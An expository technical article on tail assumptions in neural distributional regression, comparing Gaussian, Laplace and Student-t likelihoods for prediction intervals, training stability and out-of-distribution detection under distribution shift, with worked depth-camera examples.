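# Tail assumptions in regression models: their effect on prediction intervals and out-of-distribution detection after a distribution shift

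## Predictive distributions, tails and distribution shift

Distributional regression predicts a full probability distribution for an outcome, given an input. Klein (2024), in *Distributional Regression for Data Analysis*, contrasts it with classical regression, which models only the average outcome. Most distributional models assume a likelihood family, a shape such as the Gaussian bell curve, and fit its centre and width to the data. The family also determines the tail, meaning how fast probability falls off far from the predicted value. Training data provide little evidence about the tail because large errors are rare. The tail assumption matters most when conditions change after training, because large errors may then become common.

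In *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022) trained neural networks to predict the distance to whatever each pixel shows in a colour photograph of a room. The correct answers came from a Kinect, a consumer depth camera that sometimes returns no usable reading, leaving a dark spot in the depth image. Nair and colleagues added simulated faults of this kind to the training data, then gave the trained networks photographs of streets. For one pixel, such a network might predict a depth of 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The probability this implies for a reading at 4.0 metres depends on the assumed distribution family.

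### Three densities and their tails

Write $x$ for the photograph and $y$ for the depth at one pixel. The network outputs a location $\mu(x)$, which sets the centre, and a scale, which sets the spread. The Gaussian density has scale $\sigma(x)$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The Laplace density has scale $b(x)$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|y-\mu|}{b}\right)$$

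The Student-t density has scale $\tau(x)$ and a further parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$, which sets the weight of the tail:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\nu\pi}\,\tau}\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only makes the total probability one. Smaller $\nu$ means a heavier tail. The density approaches the Gaussian as $\nu$ goes to infinity, and at $\nu=1$ it is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (2026), a particle-physics paper, notes that a network needs only one more output than in the Gaussian case to let $\nu$ vary with the input. Many users keep $\nu$ fixed for all inputs.

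*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses the Student-t for the errors of a body-pose model. A Student-t error can also be described as a draw from a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is itself drawn from a gamma distribution with mean one. Most draws of $\lambda$ give ordinary noise, but occasionally $\lambda$ is close to zero and the error is very large. The errors of a depth camera that mostly works follow roughly this pattern.

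The three scales are not interchangeable, because the variance is $\sigma^2$ for the Gaussian, $2b^2$ for the Laplace and, when $\nu>2$, $\tau^2\nu/(\nu-2)$ for the Student-t. The Student-t variance is infinite for $1<\nu\le 2$, and for $\nu\le 1$ the mean does not exist. A fair comparison therefore matches the variances first. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, do this with $\nu=5$, setting $\tau=\hat\sigma\sqrt{3/5}$ apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability. *Beyond MSE* (2025), on time series forecasting, also uses $\nu=5$, as a moderately heavy tail, and matches the Laplace variance to the Gaussian variance. For a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, matching all three variances with $\nu=5$ gives $\sigma=10$, $b\approx7.1$ and $\tau\approx7.7$ centimetres.

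Let $z$ be the distance from the centre in units of the scale. The log-density falls below its peak by $z^2/2$ for the Gaussian, by $|z|$ for the Laplace and by $\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log(1+z^2/\nu)$ for the Student-t. For large $|z|$, the Student-t drop grows like $(\nu+1)\log|z|$. So when a large error doubles, the Gaussian drop quadruples and the Laplace drop doubles, but the Student-t drop increases only by a constant, about 4.2 for $\nu=5$. The table gives the corresponding probabilities for the pixel at 3.0 metres, with all three families having a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

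| Chance of an error larger than | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, $\nu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 30 cm | 0.27% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 50 cm | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 750 |
| 1 m | 1 in $7\times10^{22}$ | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The ordering by tail weight holds only far from the centre. An error beyond 10 centimetres is *less* likely under the heavier-tailed families, because at equal variance they also put more probability close to the prediction. The Student-t overtakes the Laplace only at about four standard deviations.

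The Laplace distribution is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though the literature often calls it that. A strictly heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, and the Laplace tail is itself exponential. All moments of the Laplace (the mean, the variance and the averages of higher powers) are finite, whereas a Student-t has finite moments only of order below $\nu$. Nair and colleagues call the Laplace heavy-tailed and also say that they picked it for its "well-defined moments". *Towards Robust Probabilistic Modeling on SO(3) via Rotation Laplace Distribution* (2023), on predicting rotations, uses the same label, and Hsia and colleagues list Laplace noise among their heavy-tailed and skewed cases. In these papers, the label is relative to the Gaussian. With a Laplace, an outlier adds less to the training loss and so shifts the fit less. The wording in *An Information-Theoretic Framework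 for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), "a heavier tail than the Gaussian", is safer. A reader who takes "heavy-tailed" to mean that a Laplace behaves like a Student-t will be wrong by a factor of about 70 in the last row of the table.

Changing the scale of a distribution can change a tail probability a good deal, even if the family stays the same. Klein fits two Gaussian models to a measure of wasting (low weight for height) in Nigerian children, one with a constant spread and one whose spread varies with age and sex. The constant-spread model underestimates the risk of severe wasting, particularly in children under ten months, and overestimates it in those over forty months. The varying-spread model also has the better (lower) Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters (5,428 against 5,462).

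### Early history

Statisticians developed most of the components of these models before neural network researchers adopted them. In 1989 Lange, Little and Taylor replaced normal errors with t-distributed ones in linear and nonlinear regression, and used the degrees of freedom to adjust robustness. Nair and colleagues cite their work among the sources of heavy-tailed modelling. Klein traces a parallel line of work on models in which more than the mean depends on the inputs, from Efron in 1986 and Cole in 1988 to Rigby and Stasinopoulos in 2005. Rigby and Stasinopoulos let every parameter of an arbitrary parametric density vary with the inputs.

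In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, applied the idea to neural networks. They added a second output for the variance, passed it through an exponential to keep it positive, and trained both outputs by maximum likelihood. They worked out only the Gaussian case but stressed that any parametric distribution with a single peak would work.

Most later work kept the Gaussian. An early exception was *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018), on the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. It used the Laplace because the network it built on already used a loss more robust to outliers than squared error. *FAST* (2026) still uses a Laplace likelihood for the same task. Hsia and colleagues describe the Gaussian as still the common choice in Bayesian neural networks, which place a distribution over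 the network's weights.

### Intervals, coverage and two kinds of uncertainty

Most users want a range from the predictive distribution. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Its endpoints are quantiles, which Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, define using the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. 5% of outcomes should fall below the 5% quantile and 95% below the 95% quantile, so the range between them is a 90% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If 90% intervals for depth contain the Kinect's reading at 84 of 100 pixels, coverage is 84%.

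Nix and Weigend in effect checked coverage on a recorded series of laser intensities. On about 24,000 points outside the training set, 63.1% of errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation and 88.0% were smaller than two; a correct Gaussian model would give 68.3% and 95.4%. They link the mismatch to non-Gaussian errors. Those may be part of the cause, but a heavier-tailed distribution with the right standard deviation would put *more* than 68.3% of errors inside one standard deviation (about 75% for both the Laplace and a Student-t with $\nu=5$). The shortfall at both one and two standard deviations suggests that the predicted standard deviations were also too small, which changing the distribution family alone does not fix.

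A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, which concerns the average outcome and not the next reading. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* separates the two with a short identity:

$$\text{outcome}-\text{prediction}=(\text{true mean}-\text{prediction})+\text{noise}$$

A prediction interval is always wider than a confidence interval because it has to cover the whole right-hand side, whereas a confidence interval covers only the bracketed term.

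The same identity gives a rough picture of two kinds of uncertainty. Under the definitions in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data-generating process, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model parameters, and in principle more data reduces it. For example, the scatter in a Kinect's repeated readings of one wall is aleatoric, while a network trained only on bedrooms has epistemic uncertainty about a street.

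Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall under either label depending on the model and the input features. For example, depth behind a pane of glass may be pure noise for a network with one camera but become predictable when a second is added. In the laser data, the only noise was rounding error from digitisation, so the variance output, which one would normally read as aleatoric, mostly measured how badly the network fitted.

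### Two ways for the data to shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change after training.

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a robot might move from flats to a warehouse while keeping the same camera and depth sensor. Long aisles and high shelves, rare in the training photographs, become common, but any given photograph still has the same distribution of possible depths. Although a model that had learned $p(y\mid x)$ perfectly everywhere would still give correct predictive distributions, real models learn it well only where they had training data.

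Under conditional shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes. Suppose the robot stays in the flats and its depth sensor drifts out of calibration, so that it measures 3.2 metres to a wall where it used to measure 3.0. The photographs are unchanged, but the model's predictions are now 20 centimetres off.

In practice, a distribution shift often changes both the inputs and their relation to the target. The street photographs that Nair and colleagues used for testing were taken with different cameras from the indoor ones, so the relation between image and depth probably changed along with the scenery.

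### Noticing a shift before and after the outcome arrives

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually means looking for a shift in the input alone, which a user can do before the outcome is known. An OOD input is one drawn from a distribution other than the one behind the training data. A detector gives each input a score $s(x)$ and flags those above a threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) restates the result that the best possible score is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the density of the input under the new distribution divided by its density under the training one. In practice neither density is known. The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5. Neither the score nor the AUROC uses the outcome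 $y$, so no detector of this type can detect a drifting depth sensor that leaves the photographs unchanged.

The alternative is to wait for the outcome and measure how surprising it is. The natural measure is the negative log-likelihood $-\log p(y\mid x)$, minus the log of the density the model gave to the observed outcome, which is also the usual training loss. This can reveal both covariate and conditional shift if predictions get worse. But it requires the Kinect's reading, and by then the robot may have acted on the prediction.

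A model can still predict well on unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, in 264 settings with a designated OOD set. The average error was higher on the OOD data in only 153 of them. Every detector that did not use labelled OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Classifiers trained on labelled OOD examples had AUROCs close to 1.0 in several settings, so some of the networks' internal features did carry a usable signal. Detection may be unusually hard on materials data. Still, users care about the rise in error, which can only be computed from outcomes, and as *MOOD* points out, it cannot show in advance whether detection will work.

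The tail assumption affects these two kinds of detection differently. Before the outcome arrives, the predicted spread from a single distributional model can serve as a score, often measured by entropy. For all three families, with $\nu$ fixed, the entropy equals the logarithm of the scale plus a constant. Ranking photographs by entropy is therefore the same as ranking them by scale, and applying a different family's entropy formula to the same fitted scales would not change the ranking. The tail can matter only indirectly, because training under a different likelihood may produce different scales.

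Once the outcome is observed, the tail determines how surprising an extreme value is. Suppose the earlier pixel, predicted at 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, reads 4.0 metres. The log-density is then 50 below its peak under the Gaussian, 14.1 below under the Laplace and 10.6 below under the Student-t with $\nu=5$. If each family is the true one, the average drop is only 0.5 for the Gaussian, 1 for the Laplace and about 0.66 for the Student-t. One bad pixel therefore counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones under the Gaussian, and as much as about fifteen under either of the others. If the reading was a Kinect fault, the Gaussian has produced a strong false alarm. If the robot has just moved out into the street, the large drop is useful, and with a heavier tail it will take more readings to detect the shift.

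## Fitting a Gaussian, Laplace or Student-t likelihood

Maximum likelihood training is meant to find the network weights that minimize the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the training data. A faulty depth reading that adds 50 to the Gaussian loss therefore influences the network's predictions, and the likelihood family determines how strongly.

### How hard a large residual pulls

Write $r=y-\mu(x)$ for the residual, the gap between the observed and the predicted value. Leaving out constants, the loss from one observation is

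$$L_{\text{Gauss}}=\log\sigma+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad L_{\text{Laplace}}=\log b+\frac{|r|}{b},\qquad L_{t}=\log\tau+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right)$$

The Student-t loss has further terms in $\nu$ alone, which matter only if training also fits $\nu$. In each loss, a larger scale reduces the residual term but increases the log-scale term. Without the log-scale term, the network could lower its loss by predicting ever larger scales.

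If the scale is the same for all inputs, minimizing the Gaussian loss gives the same location as minimizing mean squared error, and minimizing the Laplace loss gives the same location as minimizing mean absolute error. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) uses this to convert existing forecasting networks by adding an output for the scale. Networks trained with squared error get the Gaussian likelihood, and those trained with absolute error get the Laplace.

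Gradient descent moves $\mu$ by an amount proportional to minus the derivative of the loss. That quantity is the pull of the residual on the prediction:

$$\text{Gaussian: }\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\qquad\text{Laplace: }\frac{\operatorname{sign}(r)}{b}\qquad\text{Student-t: }\frac{(\nu+1)\,r}{\nu\tau^2+r^2}$$

The table gives these values for the depth pixel, with each family's parameters set to give a standard deviation of 10 centimetres ($\sigma=10$, $b\approx7.1$, and $\tau\approx7.7$ with $\nu=5$).

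| Residual | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, $\nu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 30 cm | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 m | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The Gaussian pull grows without limit as the residual grows, while the Laplace pull depends only on the residual's sign. The Student-t pull rises until $|r|=\tau\sqrt{\nu}$, about 17 centimetres here, and then falls towards zero, so a reading wrong by 10 metres has almost no influence on the prediction.

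There is theoretical support for limiting the pull of large residuals. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (Ding, Li and Xue, 2025) analyses deep networks trained with the quantile loss, which at the median is the absolute error of a constant-scale Laplace fit, or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. It proves that large estimation errors are about as improbable as they would be under light-tailed noise, even when the noise has infinite variance. These bounds are for the predicted location and do not cover the case where the same network also learns its scale.

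For errors larger than $\tau\sqrt{\nu}$, the Student-t loss is concave and its gradient shrinks as the error grows. The loss can therefore have several minima in $\mu$, and a network that starts with poor predictions and a small $\tau$ gets only small gradients from its worst errors. Setting the initial scale close to the expected error mostly avoids these problems.

### What the location estimates when the noise is skewed

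With symmetric noise that has a mean, all three locations aim at the same point. With skewed noise they do not. At the best fit the pulls sum to zero. For the Gaussian this means that the residuals themselves sum to zero, which makes $\mu$ the mean. For the Laplace, as many residuals must lie above $\mu$ as below, which makes it the median. For the Student-t, the condition is

$$\sum_i w_i r_i=0,\qquad w_i=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+r_i^2/\tau^2}$$

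so $\mu$ is a weighted mean in which distant observations count for less.

Suppose five readings of a wall's length are 3 metres plus 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 centimetres. The mean excess over 3 metres is 4 centimetres and the median is 2. A Student-t with $\nu=5$ and jointly fitted location and scale is centred at an excess of about 2.4 centimetres, because the longest reading gets about a third of the weight of each of the others. This centre has no standard name, and it moves if $\nu$ or $\tau$ changes. If the network predicts $\nu$ separately for each input, the degree to which outlying readings are down-weighted also varies between inputs.

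The right location depends on the use. Forecasting a month's electricity cost from hourly prices, for example, involves adding up predictions, which requires means. A Laplace or Student-t location will be systematically too low if prices have a long upper tail, and more training data won't remove that bias. For estimating the depth of one wall from readings that are occasionally spuriously long, the mean is the worst of the three locations.

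### The fitted scales

Now suppose that $n$ residuals share one scale. In a network, these would be the errors on inputs whose spreads the network cannot tell apart. Setting the derivative of the summed loss with respect to the scale to zero gives

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2,\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_i |r_i|,\qquad \hat\tau^2=\frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i^2$$

The Gaussian scale is the root mean square residual, and the Laplace scale is the mean absolute residual. The Student-t scale $\tau$ is a weighted root mean square residual, with the same weights $w_i$ as before. Because those weights depend on $\tau$, the last equation must be solved iteratively, starting from a guess for $\tau$ and then updating the weights and $\tau$ in turn until $\tau$ stops changing.

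In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) derives the Student-t gradients for use in neural networks. The printed derivative with respect to the scale mistakenly has the square of the scale in a denominator instead of the cube. This error affects gradients coded by hand from the paper, but automatic differentiation of the loss avoids it.

If nine residuals have size 1 and one has size 10, with the location fixed at zero, the Gaussian scale is $\sigma=\sqrt{109/10}\approx3.30$ and the Laplace scale is $b=19/10=1.9$. The Student-t scale with $\nu=5$ is $\tau\approx1.47$. The Student-t fit gives the large residual a weight of 0.12 and each small one a weight of 1.10. A 95% interval extends $1.96\,\sigma$, $3.00\,b$ or $2.57\,\tau$ to each side of the prediction, so the half-widths are about 6.5, 5.7 and 3.8. The table adds two variants of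 the example.

| 95% half-width | All ten of size 1 | One of size 10 | One of size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.0 | 6.5 | 62 |
| Laplace | 3.0 | 5.7 | 33 |
| Student-t, $\nu=5$ | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

With no outlier, the Gaussian interval is the narrowest of the three. Adding one outlier makes it the widest and the Student-t interval the narrowest. As the outlier grows, the Gaussian and Laplace intervals widen in proportion to it, while the Student-t interval levels off at about 4.1.

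The fitted models give an error of 10 or more a probability of about 1 in 400 for the Gaussian, 1 in 190 for the Laplace and 1 in 960 for the Student-t, although such an error occurred once in ten observations. The Student-t has the heaviest tail but gives this error the lowest probability because its fitted scale is so much smaller. Its tail probability exceeds the Gaussian's only for errors somewhat above 11. The usual description of the Student-t as the cautious choice assumes equal variances, and fitting to data with outliers does not keep them equal.

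### Recording errors and real rare events

If the residual of size 10 was a recording error, the Student-t result is the right one. A robot that avoids walls needs the distance to the wall, and an interval widened to allow for dropped Kinect readings would describe the sensor's faults instead. Nair and colleagues wanted this kind of robustness when they trained a Laplace model on depth labels with simulated faults.

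If the residual was a real event, the narrow interval is dangerous, and the largest residuals are often the events that matter most. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) fits a Student-t to a health index for silicon carbide power electronics, where the largest residuals occur in the cycles in which a bond wire lifts off. The paper's reason for using the Student-t is that a squared loss amplifies the gradients from those cycles and tends to destabilise training. That may well be true, but the down-weighting that stabilises training also reduces the influence of the failures on the fitted centre and spread. The danger is smaller if the inputs carry some warning of a lift-off, because the network predicts all three Student-t parameters for each cycle and can widen the distribution in time. Without such a warning, the intervals will mostly describe healthy operation.

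A narrower interval does not always have lower coverage. Pourkamali-Anaraki simulated 1,000 training points around a straight line and gave a tenth of them extra noise with three times the usual standard deviation. The test points came from the same process, so outliers were expected there too. Nominal 90% intervals from both the Gaussian and the Student-t network contained 95% of the 100 test points, but the Student-t intervals were 18% narrower on average (5.20 against 6.36). However, 90% intervals can miss most of the outliers and still have adequate coverage. The result is weak evidence about 99% intervals, whose coverage would depend on how many outliers they contain.

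A Kinect fault and a glass door can produce the same residual, so telling faults from real events requires checking the largest residuals against sensor logs or the original photographs. Known faults can be removed from the training set, after which the choice of likelihood matters less. Real events should stay in, and it is then more useful to check whether an additional input would have predicted them.

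### Choosing the outputs and keeping the scale positive

The first design decision is whether the network should predict only a location or also a scale. With only a location, the spread is the same for all inputs, and a user can compute it from the residuals after training. A scale output lets the spread vary with the input. It can be a second output layer on shared internal features or a complete second network. Cataldo tried both on electricity price forecasting. For the smallest of his three models, the average squared error was 0.2981 with two networks, 0.2990 with a shared network and 0.3095 with no scale output. Sharing takes less compute and seems to lose little accuracy.

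Forecasting networks often standardise each input series by subtracting its recent mean $m$ and dividing by its recent standard deviation $v$. Converting a prediction back to the original units means multiplying the location by $v$ and adding $m$, but multiplying the scale by $v$ alone. Someone who adds a scale output to an existing network can easily forget to rescale it, which leaves the intervals in the wrong units.

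A network's raw output $c$ can be any number, but a scale must be positive. One solution is to take the exponential, as Nix and Weigend did. *The segmentation ceiling* (2026), which estimates from heart videos how much blood the left ventricle pumps out, has the network predict $\log\sigma^2$ and exponentiates it. It also restricts the log-variance to a fixed range and sets the initial weights so that $\sigma$ starts near the expected error. The other common solution is the softplus function, $\log(1+e^{c})$. It behaves like the exponential for very negative $c$ but grows only linearly for large $c$, so a moderate change in $c$ cannot multiply a large scale several times over.

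Neither function prevents a scale from shrinking almost to zero, so many implementations add a floor. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.layers.distributions*, from the open-source library TorchUncertainty, applies softplus and then a minimum of $10^{-6}$, which is a thousandth of a millimetre for depths in metres. A floor this small prevents division by zero but not overconfidence. A hard limit also cuts off the gradient, so an input whose scale has hit the floor no longer contributes a gradient that could raise the scale.

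Scales can also grow too large early in training. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) lists three remedies: a mild penalty on the weights that determine the variance, a limit on the log-variance, and a warm-up period in which the likelihood term dominates the loss.

### Choosing the degrees of freedom

The simplest way to choose $\nu$ for the Student-t is to fix it in advance, as Hsia and colleagues do. The tail shape is then an assumption, and the data determine only the location and scale.

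The second option is to learn a single $\nu$ for all inputs, which adds one trainable parameter. Every residual in the training set then contributes to the estimate, which helps because information about the tail is scarce. For example, with the ten residuals above and the location at zero, the likelihood is highest at a $\nu$ of about 1.9, but it is less than four times the likelihood at $\nu=5$. One more or one fewer outlier would change the estimate considerably.

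The third option is to predict $\nu$ for each input, as Pourkamali-Anaraki and *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* do. This makes sense if some inputs are more prone to outliers than others. For example, depth readings near glass may go wrong more often than readings of plaster. But the network has to learn these differences from a few extreme residuals, and a large $\tau$ or a small $\nu$ can explain a moderate error equally well. For most data sets, a single $\nu$ seems the safer default.

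Evidential regression produces a Student-t indirectly. The network predicts the parameters of a distribution over a Gaussian's mean and variance, and averaging over that distribution gives a Student-t for the outcome. *Evidential Neural Radiance Fields* (2026) does this for the colours in a reconstructed 3D scene. One of the network's outputs, $\alpha$, sets the degrees of freedom to $2\alpha$, so the tail weight varies by input even though nobody explicitly chose a tail.

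A learned $\nu$ needs a lower limit because the variance grows rapidly as $\nu$ approaches 2. It is $3\tau^2$ at $\nu=3$, $21\tau^2$ at $\nu=2.1$ and $201\tau^2$ at $\nu=2.01$. Quantiles change much less, with the 95% half-width rising only from $3.18\tau$ at $\nu=3$ to $4.30\tau$ at $\nu=2$. Prediction intervals should therefore come from the quantiles of the Student-t and never from a multiple of its standard deviation, which near $\nu=2$ is almost useless for predicting where outcomes will fall.

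Pourkamali-Anaraki sets $\nu=\text{softplus}(c)+1$. This guarantees that the mean exists, but $\nu$ can still fall between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite. Adding 2 instead guarantees a finite variance, though it can still be very large. PyTorch accepts any positive $\nu$ and returns "not a number" for the mean when $\nu$ is 1 or less. The loss remains finite, so training can continue without any sign of the problem.

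### When a larger variance replaces a better prediction

A network with a variance output can reduce its loss on a badly predicted point by improving the mean or raising the variance. Raising the variance is often easier, but it makes the mean harder to improve because the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean has magnitude $|r|/\sigma^2$, where $r$ is the residual.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which training with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) fits the mean poorly. They trained networks to fit a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve closely within 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian NLL the fit was still poor after ten million. The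 network trained with the NLL first found roughly the best straight line and set its variance to match the errors. It then began to fit the curve from one side, while the rest of its prediction stayed flat with a large variance.

The network got stuck because the points it already fitted well produced much larger gradients than the points it had not yet fitted. At an unfitted peak, the residual and the predicted $\sigma$ are both about 0.4, so the gradient with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude $0.4/0.4^2=2.5$. At a well-fitted point, both are about 0.01 and the magnitude is $0.01/0.01^2=100$, which is forty times as large. Under squared error, the well-fitted point's gradient would be one fortieth as large as the peak's. Seitzer and colleagues describe the effect as a change in sampling, where training behaves as if it drew each point with probability proportional to $1/\sigma^2$.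 For the unfitted part of the curve, that probability fell to about a hundredth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies the loss at each point by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_{\beta}=\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\log\sigma+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The brackets mark a stop-gradient, which treats the enclosed factor as a constant when computing derivatives. Without it, the network could lower the loss by changing the weight. The pull on the mean becomes $r/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. At $\beta=0$ the loss is the ordinary NLL, and at $\beta=1$ the mean trains exactly as it would under squared error. At $\beta=0.5$ the pull is $r/\sigma$, which equals 1 at both points in the sine example. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta=0.5$.

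In their experiments, $\beta=0.5$ reduced the root mean square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on a simulated sliding object and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot arm. In the sliding task, the points with the highest predicted variance were the most important physical interactions. On depth prediction from photographs, the error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379 and the log-likelihood worsened from −4.5 to −7.5, so a more accurate mean does not guarantee a better predictive distribution.

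$L_\beta$ cannot be used to compare models, because its weights change as the network trains. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary NLL instead. Cataldo adds that choosing between the Gaussian and Laplace families requires keeping all the constants in the NLL.

A heavier tail does not remove the problem. If the scale at one point adapts fully to the residual there, the fitted scale is $|r|$ and the pull is $1/|r|$ in all three families, so the Laplace and the Student-t have the same forty-fold imbalance on the sine curve as the Gaussian. They are steadier, though, when the predicted scale is far too small for the residual. The Gaussian pull is then $r/\sigma^2$, which can be huge, while the Laplace pull is only $1/b$ and the Student-t pull has a maximum. This may be why several researchers have found the Student-t more stable to train, and why Cataldo uses $\beta$-NLL for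 the Gaussian but the plain NLL for the Laplace.

The training failure can also distort comparisons between families. Pourkamali-Anaraki predicted a student performance index that runs from 10 to 100. With one hidden layer of eight units, the 90% intervals averaged 198 wide for the Gaussian network and 6.8 for the Student-t network. Outcomes between 10 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 45, so Gaussian intervals would average at most 148 wide if the model's variances matched its errors. The actual Gaussian intervals covered only 90.4% of outcomes, which suggests that some were enormous and many others quite narrow. With three layers of 32 units, the average Gaussian width dropped to 9.0, against 7.0 for the Student-t. The noise in the data was the same for both network sizes, so most of the original gap probably came from training rather than the tail.

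### What work since 2025 has added

$\beta$-NLL changes how fast each point trains, but it still fits the variance to training residuals, which a large network can make much smaller than its errors on new data. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that without regularisation (penalties that keep the fitted functions smooth), the Gaussian loss has no finite minimum for a sufficiently flexible model. If the predicted mean exactly equals one training outcome, the residual term at that point is zero, and the loss falls without limit as $\sigma$ there goes to zero. The same holds for the Laplace and the Student-t, since their losses also reduce to the logarithm of the scale when $r=0$.

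Wong-Toi and colleagues found that penalising only the mean or only the variance is not enough, and that the solution changes abruptly as the penalties vary. The mean follows every data point on one side of this transition and is nearly flat on the other, where the model treats almost all variation as noise. Useful fits lie in a fairly narrow region between these extremes, and repeated runs with the same settings can differ substantially near the transition. Their analysis reduces the search over two penalty strengths to a search over one.

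Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, dispute that the stuck mean is a common problem in practice. They trained modern networks on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, and stopped training when the mean predictions were most accurate on held-out data. The plain Gaussian NLL then gave mean predictions about as accurate as the alternatives. The variances did collapse towards zero, but their ranking across inputs was often right, and one scaling factor fitted on held-out data corrected them. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw poor means because they stopped training at the best validation NLL. That cannot explain the sine curve, where training ran a hundred times longer than fitting with squared error needed. However, that example has a single input and almost no noise, so it may be unusually hard for the NLL.

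Their own method trains the mean alone, freezes the network, and then fits a simple linear variance output on its intermediate layers, using only held-out data. On one molecular energy, it reached an NLL of −3.46, against −2.93 for the plain NLL and −2.86 for $\beta$-NLL, both after rescaling. On another energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for it to beat the other methods. It did worse than $\beta$-NLL on California house prices and on one other molecular property. The method resembles the second phase of Nix and Weigend's 1994 procedure, which also fitted the variance on data not used to fit the mean.

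The source of the residuals may matter more than the form of the loss. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) concerns networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output. Cross-fitting splits the training data and computes the residuals for each part with a mean trained on the others. $\beta$-NLL with $\beta=1$ closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between standard training and cross-fitting. The model remained overconfident, both with this loss and with one that trained the mean and variance separately. This result comes from one simulated problem, but it agrees with what Jordahn and colleagues found on real data.

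Separating the two parts of the training can also make the variance estimate worse. The "Faithful" objective, which *CAAL* (2026) uses as a baseline for atmospheric data, trains the mean and the internal features with squared error and uses the NLL to train only the variance output. Fitting the variance then cannot harm the mean, but features learned for the mean may lack the information that predicts the spread, as Jordahn and colleagues point out. In their molecular tests, this objective often had the worst NLL of the objectives compared. *CAAL* also compares "Natural Laplace", which uses a Gaussian likelihood with a different parameterisation despite its name.

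Learning a scale sometimes improves the point forecast. Cataldo compared three forecasting models with and without a scale output on five electricity markets, under two error measures. The scale output helped in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and both exceptions came from one model on the German market. Average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%. A plausible reason is that electricity prices have noisy periods, and giving those less weight helps the network learn from the calmer ones. The evidence comes from one author and one type of data, but it suggests that weighting by $1/\sigma^2$ is harmful only when the large residuals are learnable.

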